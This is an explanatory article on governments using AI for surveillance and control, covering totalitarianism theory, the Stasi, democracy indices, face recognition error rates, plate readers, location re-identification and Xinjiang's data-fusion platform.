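# Government use of AI to control citizens, and the risk of a totalitarian system that spans countries

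## Surveillance, authoritarian rule and totalitarian rule: the terms and the history

Governments have always watched some of the people they rule. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer programs that learn patterns from data and use them to classify, predict or write. It affects how many people a government can watch and how closely. In both democracies and dictatorships, police forces, welfare offices and security services use such programs to pick faces out of a crowd, combine records from separate offices, mark people as risky, and read or delete what people write.

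The claim that governments now use AI to control citizens is often run together with the claim that this use could grow into one totalitarian system over many countries, but the two need different evidence. Documents can settle the first. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), for example, uses procurement notices, technical audits and press investigations to trace six systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia from first idea to daily use. The second claim is a forecast about a system that does not yet exist, so the case for it has to rest on arguments from technology, politics and history. "Transnational totalitarian computer system" would be a fair description of such a system. The phrase has no established origin or agreed meaning, but taken literally it would require control that reaches across borders and into private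 life and belief, with machines doing much of the work that officials and informers once did.

### Watching a suspect and watching everyone

Surveillance means systematically watching people or gathering information about them for a purpose such as catching, protecting or controlling them. A detective following a named suspect is one example. Mass surveillance means collecting or analysing data on a whole population rather than on named suspects, as when a camera network checks every passer-by or an agency stores everyone's phone records. Officials gather the data before they suspect anyone, then search it for suspects.

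A state can do this without being a dictatorship. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how widely the agency collected communications, and German commentators immediately compared it with the Stasi, the secret police of communist East Germany. Spiekermann (2014), in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad*, a collection of historians' essays, calls the comparison historically inaccurate, though powerful with the public. Roland Jahn, who then ran the archive of Stasi files, said the difference was one of purpose, because the Stasi existed to secure the power of one party, while Western services have, or at least claim, the task of protecting citizens' freedom. Journalists added that no court or parliament oversaw the Stasi. Wolfgang Schmidt, a former Stasi lieutenant colonel, saw no structural difference, since in his view every intelligence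 service wants information on all citizens. Schmidt had an obvious interest in equating the two. Still, Jahn's distinction depends on law and purpose, and a new government can change both and keep the stored data.

### Authoritarian and totalitarian rule

Authoritarian rule is government with little political competition and few checks on those in power. Sania and colleagues take a similar definition from the political scientist Juan Linz, whose 1964 essay used Franco's Spain as its model. They also distinguish authoritarian regimes from authoritarian practices, which can also occur under elected governments.

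Writers disagree about how broadly to apply the related phrase "digital authoritarianism". Early users applied it only to authoritarian regimes. Dall'Agnola (2024), in *Illiberal Technologies*, reserves it for state control that aims to destroy accountability, and proposes "digital illiberalism" for subtler intrusions, often against particular groups, that leave democratic institutions in place. Under these definitions, China's monitoring of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, could count as illiberal rather than authoritarian because it singles out one ethnic group. Dall'Agnola accepts this reading and concedes that the distinction is often unclear. That odd classification of the Uyghur case is a good reason to prefer the broader usage, in which digital authoritarianism is the use of digital technology to watch, repress or manipulate a population under any type of government.

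Totalitarian rule goes further than authoritarian rule by trying to control private life, belief and association as well as politics. Many authoritarian rulers care little what people think in private as long as nobody opposes them in public, but a totalitarian ruler wants people to agree. The word "totalitarian" came from Fascist Italy, and in the 1930s outside observers extended it to Stalin's Soviet Union and Hitler's Germany.

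The political theorist Hannah Arendt gave the most demanding definition of totalitarianism in *The Origins of Totalitarianism*. Brooker's *Non-Democratic Regimes* quotes her as saying that it seeks "the permanent domination of each single individual in each and every sphere of life". In Brooker's account of the theory, ideology aims to remake human nature, which gives the regime both a reason and a plan for organising everything people do. Ideology also works inside the mind, so that people are controlled from within. Arendt's definition is hard for outsiders to apply because it rests on what a regime seeks, and a regime can seek total domination without coming near it.

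The political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski offered something easier to check. Friedrich and Brzezinski (1965), in *Totalitarian dictatorship and autocracy*, compared the Soviet and Fascist systems and found a shared set of six features. In the condensed form of the teaching page *The Totalitarian Syndrome*, they are:

1. an elaborate ideology that covers the whole of life and looks forward to a perfected final age;
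2. a single mass party, typically under one man, the dictator;
3. a system of terror, physical or psychological, in the hands of the party or the secret police;
4. near-complete control of mass communication, which modern technology makes possible;
5. a similar control of weapons;
6. central direction of the economy.

The two writers held that older autocracies had lacked the technology for this. *The General Characteristics of Totalitarian Dictatorship* (1969) describes totalitarian dictatorship as "the adaptation of autocracy to twentieth-century industrial society".

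Their list reflects the technology of the broadcast age. It includes control of mass communication, which governs what people hear, but no item covers what the state learns about each person. Yet a secret police cannot terrorise its opponents without knowing who they are. Sania and colleagues, who also list six characteristics, but of authoritarian practice, fill this gap. They count invasive monitoring as part of information control and add "anticipatory repression", meaning coercion or intimidation before anyone has acted.

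Critics objected that the features were so vague that scholars could apply the label to a great many states as they saw fit. Nearly every modern government, for instance, controls most of the heavy weapons on its territory. The list can also be too strict, since a one-party state that closely watched and censored its people but left much of its economy in private hands would lack the sixth feature. The model also assumes one party in one state, and it doesn't cover rule over several countries or how long such rule could last. Duration is the concern of recent writers on "stable totalitarianism", which is totalitarian rule that lasts for many centuries or without end.

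### The Stasi and the limit of human attention

Until recently, a state that wanted to know everything about everyone did not have enough people to do it. An officer needed an hour to listen to an hour of recorded conversation. Somebody had to open each letter, judge what it meant, write a report and file it, and a second official had to read the report. Governments could collect more than they could review, so they had to choose whom to watch.

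East Germany pushed against this limit harder than any other state. By the 1980s, according to Gieseke's *The History of the Stasi*, its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had become the largest secret-police apparatus in the world in proportion to population. In 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, whom it called unofficial collaborators, according to the Stasi Records Archive. Based on the population of 16 million given in DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), there was about one employee for every 176 inhabitants and one informer for every 85.

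Historians have contested the informer figure. Spiekermann describes the dispute over a 2013 book in which Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, a historian at the archive, argued that the usual number of about 190,000 was far too high. His reasons were that recruiters under pressure had exaggerated, turnover was fast, and the statistics counted some people twice. He offered no replacement figure, so one in 85 is best read as an upper estimate. He also estimated that only 40,000 to 50,000 of the full-time staff did surveillance work, or one for every 320 to 400 inhabitants, which was still far more than in any other Eastern bloc state.

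The Stasi Records Archive holds about 111 kilometres of documents, including 12 kilometres of file cards from some 5,700 separate card indexes. Combining what different offices knew about one person meant slowly searching cards by hand. From the 1970s the Stasi relied less on open violence and more on *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition", an intensive, hidden campaign to break a person psychologically. Spiekermann cites estimates of between 1,000 and 10,000 direct victims, and some scholars take the small number as a sign that the Stasi lacked the resources to do more.

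Historians disagree about whether East Germany was still totalitarian by then. Some see the quieter methods as a "subtle totalitarianism". Others point to its organised opposition, which a totalitarian state by definition should not allow. That opposition helped to bring the regime down in 1989, and the Stasi gave way with little resistance. A shortage of staff only partly explains the Stasi's failure. It also had fixed ideas of who the enemy was, the party's leaders wanted reports that confirmed what they already believed, and East Germans could follow Western media. Spiekermann concludes that intelligence services can prolong a regime but cannot stop people losing trust in its leaders. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI removes the limit on human attention, but even if it does, the other weaknesses would remain.

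### Three kinds of program

Most of the AI relevant here depends on machine learning. *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* (Feldstein, 2019) describes this as a repeated statistical process in which a system takes in data and tries to derive a rule that explains the data or predicts new data. Governments apply it to pictures, records and text.

Face recognition programs compare a picture of an unknown person with stored pictures of known people. The program turns each face into a face template, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person and different for pictures of two people. It reports a match when the similarity between two templates passes a threshold that the operator sets. A low threshold finds more of the people on the watchlist, the people the operator is looking for, but also flags more strangers by mistake. In 2018, a Malaysian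 auxiliary police force announced a partnership with the Chinese company Yitu to compare images from officers' body cameras with a central database. This is one of several cases that Feldstein collects.

Other programs score people from records. They join records from separate databases into one profile, a step called data fusion, and turn the profile into a risk score, a number or category that marks a person for attention or penalty. A machine-learning version is trained on past cases with known outcomes, such as proven fraud, to find which details went with the outcome, and it weights those details when it scores a new person. Bias in the past cases can carry over into the scores. If officials used to investigate one district more than others, the program will tend to rate people from that district as suspect. Sania and colleagues found that the features that enable authoritarian practice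 include encoding traits that identify members of vulnerable groups and diverting ordinary administrative data to law enforcement and political punishment.

Developers train language models on very large collections of text, typically by having them predict the next piece of a passage. The resulting programs can summarise, classify, translate and write. In 2019, Feldstein was already describing programs that crawled social media for signs of opposition. Simple tools of this kind look for listed words, which writers can avoid. A language model can follow an instruction in ordinary language, such as to find complaints about a local official, and apply it to messages that use none of the expected words, for a small fraction of what a human reader would cost. It can also write messages that appear to come from invented citizens.

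Sania and colleagues expected democracies and autocracies to differ sharply in the features that enable authoritarian practice, but they found these features in both, in varying combinations. They studied six systems, which they chose partly because enough public information about them existed in English. That sample cannot show how common the features are, but it does refute the idea that only autocracies have them.

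### How many people live under authoritarian governments

Because these tools are found everywhere, much depends on whether courts, parliaments and voters can stop a government that misuses them. Two yearly reports measure this. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg combines the judgements of thousands of country experts and sorts countries into four types. The table gives the counts for the end of 2025 from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

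| Type of government | What defines it | Countries | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, and equality before the law | 31 | 7% |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with adequate freedom of expression and association | 56 | 19% |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom or fairness | 57 | 46% |
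| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | 28% |

By this count, there are 92 autocracies, and 74 per cent of the world's people live in them, up from 50 per cent in 2005. The number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105, because some countries are close to the line between autocracy and democracy. None of the four types is called totalitarian, and a closed autocracy may or may not interfere in people's private lives, so the figures don't show how many people live under totalitarian rule.

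Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, assesses the rights people have in practice, so it counts restrictions by insurgents as well as governments. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives each country up to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, for a maximum of 100. It then rates the country Free, Partly Free or Not Free based on its results for political rights and civil liberties. China scored 9 for 2025, Russia 12 and the United States 81. Democracy Without Borders reports that, of the 195 countries and 13 territories covered, 89 were rated Free, 52 Partly Free and 67 Not Free. The share of the world's people living in Free countries has fallen from 46 to 21 per cent in two decades, according to humanrightsdefenders.blog's *Freedom House report* (2026).

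India accounts for much of the fall in both series. Freedom House moved it from Free to Partly Free in 2020, and V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy. Our World in Data, which uses the same four regime types as V-Dem, finds that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, a drop that includes India's 1.4 billion people. Freedom House still rates the United States Free after a loss of 3 points in 2025. In V-Dem's report, however, Nord and colleagues say the country is no longer a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years, though they place it close enough to the line that measurement error could put it on either side.

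Freedom House counted 54 countries that became less free in 2025 and 35 that became freer, the twentieth year in a row in which declines outnumbered gains. Of the 87 countries it rated Free in 2005, 76 have kept that rating throughout. But of the 59 countries rated Partly Free in 2005, 19 have dropped to Not Free and only 9 have risen to Free, according to a Freedom House press release. Freedom House attributes the largest declines to armed conflict, coups, the erosion of democratic institutions and crackdowns by authoritarian leaders, and does not list technology as a separate cause. Media freedom, personal expression and due process have declined the most over the twenty years.

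## Recognising and following people in public places

Face recognition lets a government identify people in a crowd without stopping anyone. It can then use number-plate readers and phone records to trace where those people came from and where they went. How much power this gives a government depends on how accurate the systems are and how officials handle their errors.

### From a face to an alert

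A live face recognition system compares every face in a camera's video with a watchlist. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes most of the steps. Patrick Grother works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that runs open tests of face recognition programs.

1. The program finds each face in the frame, then turns and scales it to a standard position.
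2. A neural network, a program whose settings developers have tuned on very many photographs, converts the face into a face template.
3. The program compares this template with the templates on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. It drops every score below the threshold.
5. If a score remains, an officer sees the two photographs and decides whether to stop the person.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) names cosine similarity as one way of doing the third step. For two templates a and b it is

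s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

To get a · b, the program multiplies each number in a by the number in the same position in b and adds the products. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. If templates had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. Real templates usually have hundreds of numbers. Companies put their scores on different scales, some from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, so a threshold that suits one program cannot be used for another. Scores are also not probabilities, so 0.96 does not mean a 96 per cent chance that the two pictures show the same person.

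To search stored material, investigators start with a picture of one person and look for that person in a gallery, a database of templates made earlier. The gallery may hold named passport or custody photographs. It may also hold faces from old recordings with only a time and a place. NIST gives the example of an unknown person seen in London on a certain date. An agency that keeps such entries can later look up someone who did not interest it at the time and get a list of past sightings. Live matching can't do this if it immediately deletes the templates of people it doesn't match.

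Police searches of this kind have traditionally used no similarity threshold. The program returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say eight, however poor the resemblance. If the person police are looking for is not in the gallery, all eight faces belong to other people, and a human investigator has to rule them out.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a live system scans 100,000 faces in a day. Ten of them belong to people on the watchlist, and the system finds nine. It also flags a small share of everyone else by mistake, and this false alarm rate determines how likely an alert is to be correct.

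| False alarm rate | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100 | 9 | about 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | 9 | about 47% |

In the first row, the system wrongly flags only one passer-by in a thousand, yet eleven of every twelve alerts point to the wrong person. Almost everybody who walks past is innocent, so the false alerts outnumber the few correct ones. Reaching the lower error rate in the second row would normally require a higher match threshold, which would make the system miss more of the people it is looking for. If it found seven of the ten instead of nine, about 41 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

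Longer watchlists produce more false matches because each face is compared with more people. If the false match rate for one comparison is FMR and the list has N people, the chance of at least one false match for an innocent passer-by is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, which is close to N × FMR when that product is small. Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a program that confuses one pair of strangers in a million. One innocent visitor in 2,000 sets off an alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false alarms. With 10,000 names on the list, the same program would flag about one innocent person in 100, and the system in the table would produce around 1,000 false alerts for its nine true ones. Some programs keep the false alarm rate roughly level as the list grows, but an operator can only find this out by testing.

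A court has to establish that a particular person committed the act. An alert that is right 8 per cent of the time cannot prove that by itself, though it can be a fair reason for an officer to take a second look. A government that wants to keep people off the streets can accept much weaker evidence. It needs people to believe that the cameras will find them, and news of a wrong arrest can spread that belief as well as news of a right one. Mistakes do little damage to the government, since, as NIST points out, bystanders bear the harm of false matches in watchlist use. But the government can tolerate errors only as long as protesters run a clearly higher risk of arrest than everyone else. If police picked people up at random, staying at home would offer no protection, and nobody would have a reason to obey.

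### How accurate the programs are

With good photographs, the best programs miss very few people. According to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), a program from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 per cent of the people who were in the gallery, at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 searches. The first row of the table has the same false alarm rate, so most of the officer's alerts there would be wrong even if the program missed almost no one.

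Programs further down the ranking do worse. NIST also runs a one-to-one test, which checks only whether two photographs show the same person. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the company Iris ID came 112th among more than 350 entries on border photographs. Its program missed 1.08 per cent of true pairs at a false match rate of one in a million.

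The French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claims that it came first in NIST's latest gallery test, on a gallery of 12 million people, and cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40 per cent compared with its 2025 entry. Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* repeats these claims. A buyer cannot tell from a rank and a relative gain how many people the program misses.

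The accuracy of a face recognition program depends as much on its age and version as on its maker. NIST (2020) found that one NEC program missed twenty times as many people as a slower program from the same company. Grother used old and new programs to compare two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two programs from 2024 and 2025 gave a strong match, with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. A program from 2014 gave a score that 48 per cent of pairs of strangers would reach. A police force with an old contract may therefore have a much less accurate program than the current rankings suggest.

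The new programs can also recognise people in photos taken at different ages and angles. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with earlier and later snapshots. In 2026, ten programs ranked him first with a high score even for a picture with his head turned 90 degrees. He tested only his own face and also showed failures, but the results suggest that looking away from a camera is a poor defence.

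### Who gets the false matches

Missed matches and false matches have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, misses depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. Poor lighting hides detail in dark skin, too much light hides it in fair skin, and a camera at the wrong height photographs very tall or very short people at an angle. False match rates differ between groups even when every photograph is good, because a program may rate two different people from some groups as more alike. This can happen when developers trained it on few photographs of people from those groups.

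The gaps can be very large. For one Innovatrics program from March 2023, Grother reports these false match rates at a single threshold, comparing people of the same sex, age group and country of birth:

- Polish men aged 20 to 35: about 1 in 16,000
- Kenyan women aged 20 or under: about 1 in 200
- Nigerian women over 65: about 1 in 72

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that such ratios mislead because the rates themselves are small. It says that, outside Somalia, nearly all the country-by-country rates in NIST's earlier data were below 1 per cent. That argument works for unlocking a phone, where the program makes one comparison, but not for a watchlist, where it compares each face with everyone on the list. At a false match rate of 1 per cent, a list of 500 people from one demographic group would produce a false alarm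 for more than 99 per cent of innocent passers-by from that group. Even at 0.025 per cent, the rate the association cites for Black men in one case, about 12 per cent would trigger a false alarm.

The number of false alarms also depends on who is on the list. NIST gives the example of a list of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, searched by a program that confuses two women a hundred times as often as two men. Searching for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not on the list produces about 200 false alarms for the women and 8 for the men, although women are only a fifth of the list. A police force that fills its watchlist with members of one minority therefore raises the number of false alarms for other members of that minority, including people it has no reason to suspect.

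These gaps in false match rates between groups are not an inevitable result of differences in faces. Some Chinese programs have low false match rates on Chinese faces, and NIST reports that some developers have reduced the gaps since 2019. An operator can also set the threshold high enough to limit false matches in the worst-affected group, and accept more missed matches in the others.

### From test photographs to the street

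Most of these numbers come from photographs that are very different from street video. NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences used 18.27 million images from US government databases and none from video surveillance. Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the range of pose, light, sharpness and resolution within which face recognition should work. Pedestrians move, wear hats and look at their phones, and cameras on poles film them from above.

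Face recognition can match the wrong person, as well as miss the right one, when images fall outside the conditions it is designed for. Grother shows that a turned head raises both misses and false matches, and that a face only 32 by 24 pixels can get a high score against a stranger. Even in its 2019 tests on portraits, NIST found that for at least 5 per cent of images the scores were too weak to separate true matches from false ones, so a human had to judge. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) describes NIST's separate test for recognising unposed people in video.

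Critics have concluded that NIST's tests make face recognition programs look more accurate than they are in practice. NIST agrees that its tests understate how often the programs miss a match. On false matches, it replies that its good photographs already produce large differences between groups, and that poor photographs may increase or reduce those differences, depending on the program. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, after finding that the system in its shops had generated thousands of false matches.

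### British vans, the Moscow metro and China's cameras

British police park camera vans in busy streets and match the faces of passers-by against a watchlist. Sania and colleagues counted 13 forces that used such vans, based mainly on sources they examined in mid-2025.

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched six early trials by London's Metropolitan Police and reported in 2019 that they could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. The force's own figures for the year to September 2025 are far better, with more than 3 million faces scanned, about 2,000 alerts, 962 arrests and only 10 false alerts. That is roughly one false alert for every 300,000 faces, against one for every 1,000 in the first example above. Wanted people also turned up more often than in the example, at about one face in 1,500. These figures cannot include wanted people who walked past unrecognised.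 Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people, which fits NIST's findings, though the number is too small to give a reliable rate.

If the London numbers are right, a strict threshold, good cameras and a place where wanted people are common can solve the base-rate problem. But accuracy does not determine who should be on the watchlist. Sania and colleagues cite Essex researchers who found that British operators had wide freedom to decide when using the vans was proportionate, and that procedures differed between deployments.

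Police in Moscow have used face recognition to identify protesters. Sania and colleagues describe Sfera, the face recognition system in the city's metro, as a payment system that the authorities presented as a modern convenience for passengers. By 2022 police had detained 141 residents for taking part in protests after identifying them through Sfera. Many people who had joined earlier anti-government protests also reported being arrested shortly before large holidays, when no protest was yet under way. Sfera draws on passport and local government databases, and its developers trained it partly on data from a mobile app for doxxing, the practice of exposing people by publishing their private details. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia over the arrest of Nikolay Glukhin, a lone protester whom police had traced with face recognition.

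The 141 detentions are few for a city of about 13 million. But in the arrests before holidays, errors had few consequences for the police, because they did not need to prove that anyone had committed an offence that day. Sania and colleagues found little public information on evaluations of Sfera, so its rate of wrong alerts is unknown.

China's networks are much larger and even harder to check. Skynet covers mainly cities. The later Sharp Eyes programme extends cameras to villages and lets some residents watch the footage. State television put Skynet at more than 20 million cameras in 2017. The next year, state media claimed that Skynet could scan the country's whole population in one second with 99.8 per cent accuracy.

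That second claim is hard to reconcile with the number of false matches such a search would produce. In a gallery of 1.4 billion people, a program that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million would return about 1,400 wrong people for every search. NIST's largest gallery, at 12 million, is less than a hundredth of that size. To get usable results, police would have to search shorter lists, limit the search by place, or have officers sort through candidates.

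Some Chinese cameras are used to sort people by apparent ethnic group, which is simpler than identifying them. Sania and colleagues cite several "Uyghur detection" programs connected to the cameras that supply a police database in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region. These programs need no watchlist or names. Even when they classify people correctly, they bring innocent Uyghurs to the attention of the police.

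### Cars, phones and the history of a person's movements

Number plates are easier to read than faces, and the law requires drivers to display them. A roadside reader photographs each passing car, converts its plate to text, and stores the text with the time and location. It checks the plate against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. Records of cars that are not on the list also stay in the database for as long as the operator's rules allow.

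A single sighting of a number plate reveals little, but all the sightings of one plate, sorted by time, form a route. Several weeks of routes show where the driver sleeps and works, and perhaps which mosque or clinic the driver visits. An investigator can also search for every plate that passed a certain building on a certain evening and get a rough attendance list for a meeting there.

Phone records can show where people go between cameras. A mobile network must register which mast a phone is near in order to deliver calls, so the operator can keep a log of masts and times. Many apps also collect more precise satellite positions, which advertising companies and data brokers pass on or sell. Removing names does little to protect people's identities, because the place where a phone spends most nights is usually its owner's home. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that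 four points of place and time were enough to single out 95 per cent of the 1.5 million people in a set of phone records. People can leave their phones at home, so a government can follow them more reliably by combining phone records with cameras.

The American company Flock Safety has built one of the largest networks of plate-reading cameras. According to Sania and colleagues, it has cameras in more than 6,000 US cities and connects to databases such as the FBI's national file of wanted people and stolen property. Many national police databases contain outdated or wrong entries, so officers can stop the wrong driver even when a camera reads the plate correctly.

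Flock's customers include police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations. The private customers own what their cameras collect but get no legal training. Federal agencies can get around state limits on plate data through informal sharing. Police must enter a reason for each search, but the reasons are often too vague for auditors to use, and Flock cannot detect abuse by its users. American courts are still working out what limits the constitution sets. Unlike Sfera, which one office runs, Flock's network has no single authority that could switch it off, because responsibility for it is so scattered.

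The network has also had basic security failures. Benn Jordan, a researcher and YouTuber, worked with Jon Gaines and the news site 404 Media to look for Flock's control pages through a commercial search engine. They found at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras open to the internet without a username or password, according to WBUR's radio programme *Inside the AI surveillance state*. Condor cameras use AI to pick out people and follow their movements. Sixty cameras are a small part of the network, but anyone who found the pages, including a stalker or a foreign intelligence service, could watch the same live video as the police, download a month of recordings and reach the system settings.

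## Joining records and scoring people

A camera or a phone mast can show police where somebody was. Tax files, hospital records, bank statements and school registers can show much of the rest of that person's life, but different offices keep them for different purposes. Data fusion joins these records into one profile. The Stasi had to search thousands of card indexes by hand to do this. A computer can do it in seconds if the records share a detail that identifies the person.

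### From separate files to one profile

Records are easiest to join when they share an identity number. If the tax office, a hospital and a phone company all store the same number for a customer, a program can collect every record with that number in one file. Other identifiers can then link more records. For example, once a contract ties a phone to an identity number, the phone's calls, payments and locations can be added to the owner's file. This is easy in China because every citizen has a national identity card and needs it for many public and private services.

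When records have no shared ID number, a program has to compare names, birth dates and addresses, which people can share, misspell or change. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard method in 1969. For each field, the program needs the probability m that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, and the probability u that it agrees when they belong to different people. Each field that agrees multiplies the odds of a match by m/u, and each field that disagrees multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u). The program links the records if the final odds pass a threshold.

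In a large population, a match on a few common details is weak evidence that two records belong to the same person. Suppose a register lists 10 million people, their birth dates are spread evenly over 25,000 days, and one person in 50 has a certain surname. A search for someone by that surname, date of birth and sex will return about four strangers (10,000,000 ÷ 25,000 ÷ 50 ÷ 2) as well as the right person. An address is usually enough to identify the right person, but it is often out of date for people who move a lot.

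The program then applies a rule or a model to the profile. Officials write the rules, such as flagging anyone who has been abroad for more than a year. A model computes a risk score based on past cases, and officials decide which scores count as a flag and what a flag leads to, such as a letter, a home visit, a refused payment or an arrest. If a wrong link puts a stranger's conviction into a profile, the model can flag the wrong person even when it works as designed, and the officer who acts on the flag may see only the score.

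### Four places and times

A person's movements can identify them. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) found that four points of place and time single out 95 per cent of the people in a set of phone records covering fifteen months, even though the records gave each person's location only by the hour and by the antenna that served the phone. Someone who knows four such points about a person, perhaps from a card payment, a parking ticket and two dated photographs, can usually find that person's record and see everywhere else the phone went.

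Making the data coarser helps little. The researchers found that uniqueness falls roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution, so halving the resolution lowers uniqueness by about 7 per cent.

Critics replied that 1.5 million people was a small set, and that across a whole country many people would share the same four points. One of them, Khaled El Emam, estimated that only about 1 per cent of people would be unique among some 20 million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested this by using three months of location records on one million people to measure how uniqueness fell as more people were added. Four points were still unique to 98 per cent of the one million people, and a statistical model estimated that the share would be 93 per cent among 60 million.

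That last figure is an extrapolation, so they also worked out a minimum. They proved that, if people move independently of one another, uniqueness falls more and more slowly as a set grows, so a straight line that continues the last measured slope lies below the true curve. By that line, at least 22 per cent of 60 million people would be unique with four points, and at least 87 per cent with five. El Emam's method, applied to their data, predicted that 30 per cent of one million people would be unique with two points, but about 70 per cent were.

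Results vary from place to place. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, a study of phone users in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, found that four location points singled out nearly 75 per cent of people and that more points raised this only to about 80 per cent. A government with cameras and ticket records will often have far more than four sightings of a person it is interested in.

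### The Xinjiang platform

Police in Xinjiang have taken data fusion further than any other force that outsiders have been able to study. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform, built by a state-owned military contractor, collects data on the region's residents and sends officers the names of people to investigate. The fullest account is Human Rights Watch's 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The organisation obtained the phone app that officers use with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. They examined a version from November 2017 and could not log in, so the code shows the tasks the app gave officers but very little about the central computers.

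The platform collects data from face recognition cameras, checkpoints, package deliveries, electricity meters and petrol stations, where drivers must swipe their identity cards. Some checkpoints have gates that secretly read the identifying codes of the phones people carry. Officials collect missing information on home visits, when the app prompts them to enter details such as height, blood type and political affiliation. The platform links all of this to the person's identity number.

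Much of the platform seems to work by simple rules. It prompts an investigation when, for example:

- someone other than the registered owner fills a car with petrol;
- a household uses more electricity than the platform counts as normal;
- a phone, car or identity card drops out of the records;
- a person leaves their registered area without permission, or stays abroad "too long";
- a person is related to someone who has obtained a new phone number.

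The officer then visits the person, chooses an explanation from a menu and reports whether the case needs further investigation. For high electricity use, the choices include renovation, new appliances and "no explanation". The officer also checks for 51 network tools that the app treats as suspicious, including WhatsApp. When a checkpoint flags someone, the code allows three responses: collect information, hold the person for questioning, or arrest them at once.

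The platform can also restrict people's movements when they are not in detention. After his release from detention, a man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm at the entrance to a shopping centre. Police told him to stay away from public places and said they updated the list every day.

The rules about relatives greatly increase the number of people flagged. If one rule flagged 1% of the population, and each person flagged had twenty relatives who were not related to anyone else flagged, a second rule that flagged relatives would reach 20% of the population.

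In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the China Cables, secret Chinese documents that show what happened to people the platform flagged. According to one bulletin, the platform produced 24,412 names of "suspicious persons" in about a week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally arrested 706. According to the Irish Times' *China Cables*, they put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance. Two-thirds of those flagged were in custody within days, which left little time to investigate each case. The rest included people officers could not find and dead people whose identity cards someone else was using.

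Experts who examined the documents judged them authentic, and a separate leak supports them. China's embassy in London called them "pure fabrication and fake news". It said that the centres offered vocational training and that Xinjiang had seen no terrorist incident for three years. The region had earlier suffered serious violence, including riots in 2009 that killed nearly 200 people.

That second leak is a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, which Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as close family. The platform had flagged one woman, "Ms. T", for links to sensitive countries because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about a tenth of the detentions, but did not accuse any of these people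 of violence. About four in five of them were on the list because of a relative. Other listed reasons include repeatedly switching off a phone and having studied the Quran in the 1980s. One person had lost an identity card that somebody else then used, the kind of wrong link that data fusion can produce.

Two further leaks show how much family ties and foreign contacts counted. *The Karakax List*, an analysis of a file from another Xinjiang county, covers 311 people, all of whom had spent time in the camps and were related to someone who had gone abroad and not returned. The Intercept (2021) reported on a police database that refers to monitoring of the messaging app WeChat and to banking and online shopping records. Police had flagged as terrorists former residents who applied for asylum abroad.

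It is less clear how much the software itself drove the detentions. James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor whom ICIJ consulted, describes the platform as a machine-learning system that replaces human judgement. The app's code suggests a simpler system, and Sania and colleagues also conclude that simple rules, rather than machine-learning predictions, determined who was detained. Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system does anything more advanced. The platform supplied names, but an official who worked with it told the organisation that every locality also had an arrest quota. To meet it, officers picked up drunkards, people who argued with neighbours and people they considered lazy.

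Human attention still limited the platform, as it had limited the Stasi, because automatic collection produced more alerts than people could investigate. From 2014 Xinjiang sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents, and the app graded officials on how well they completed their tasks. The same official admitted that he and his colleagues could not finish the checks properly, so they asked leading questions and recorded that everything was fine.

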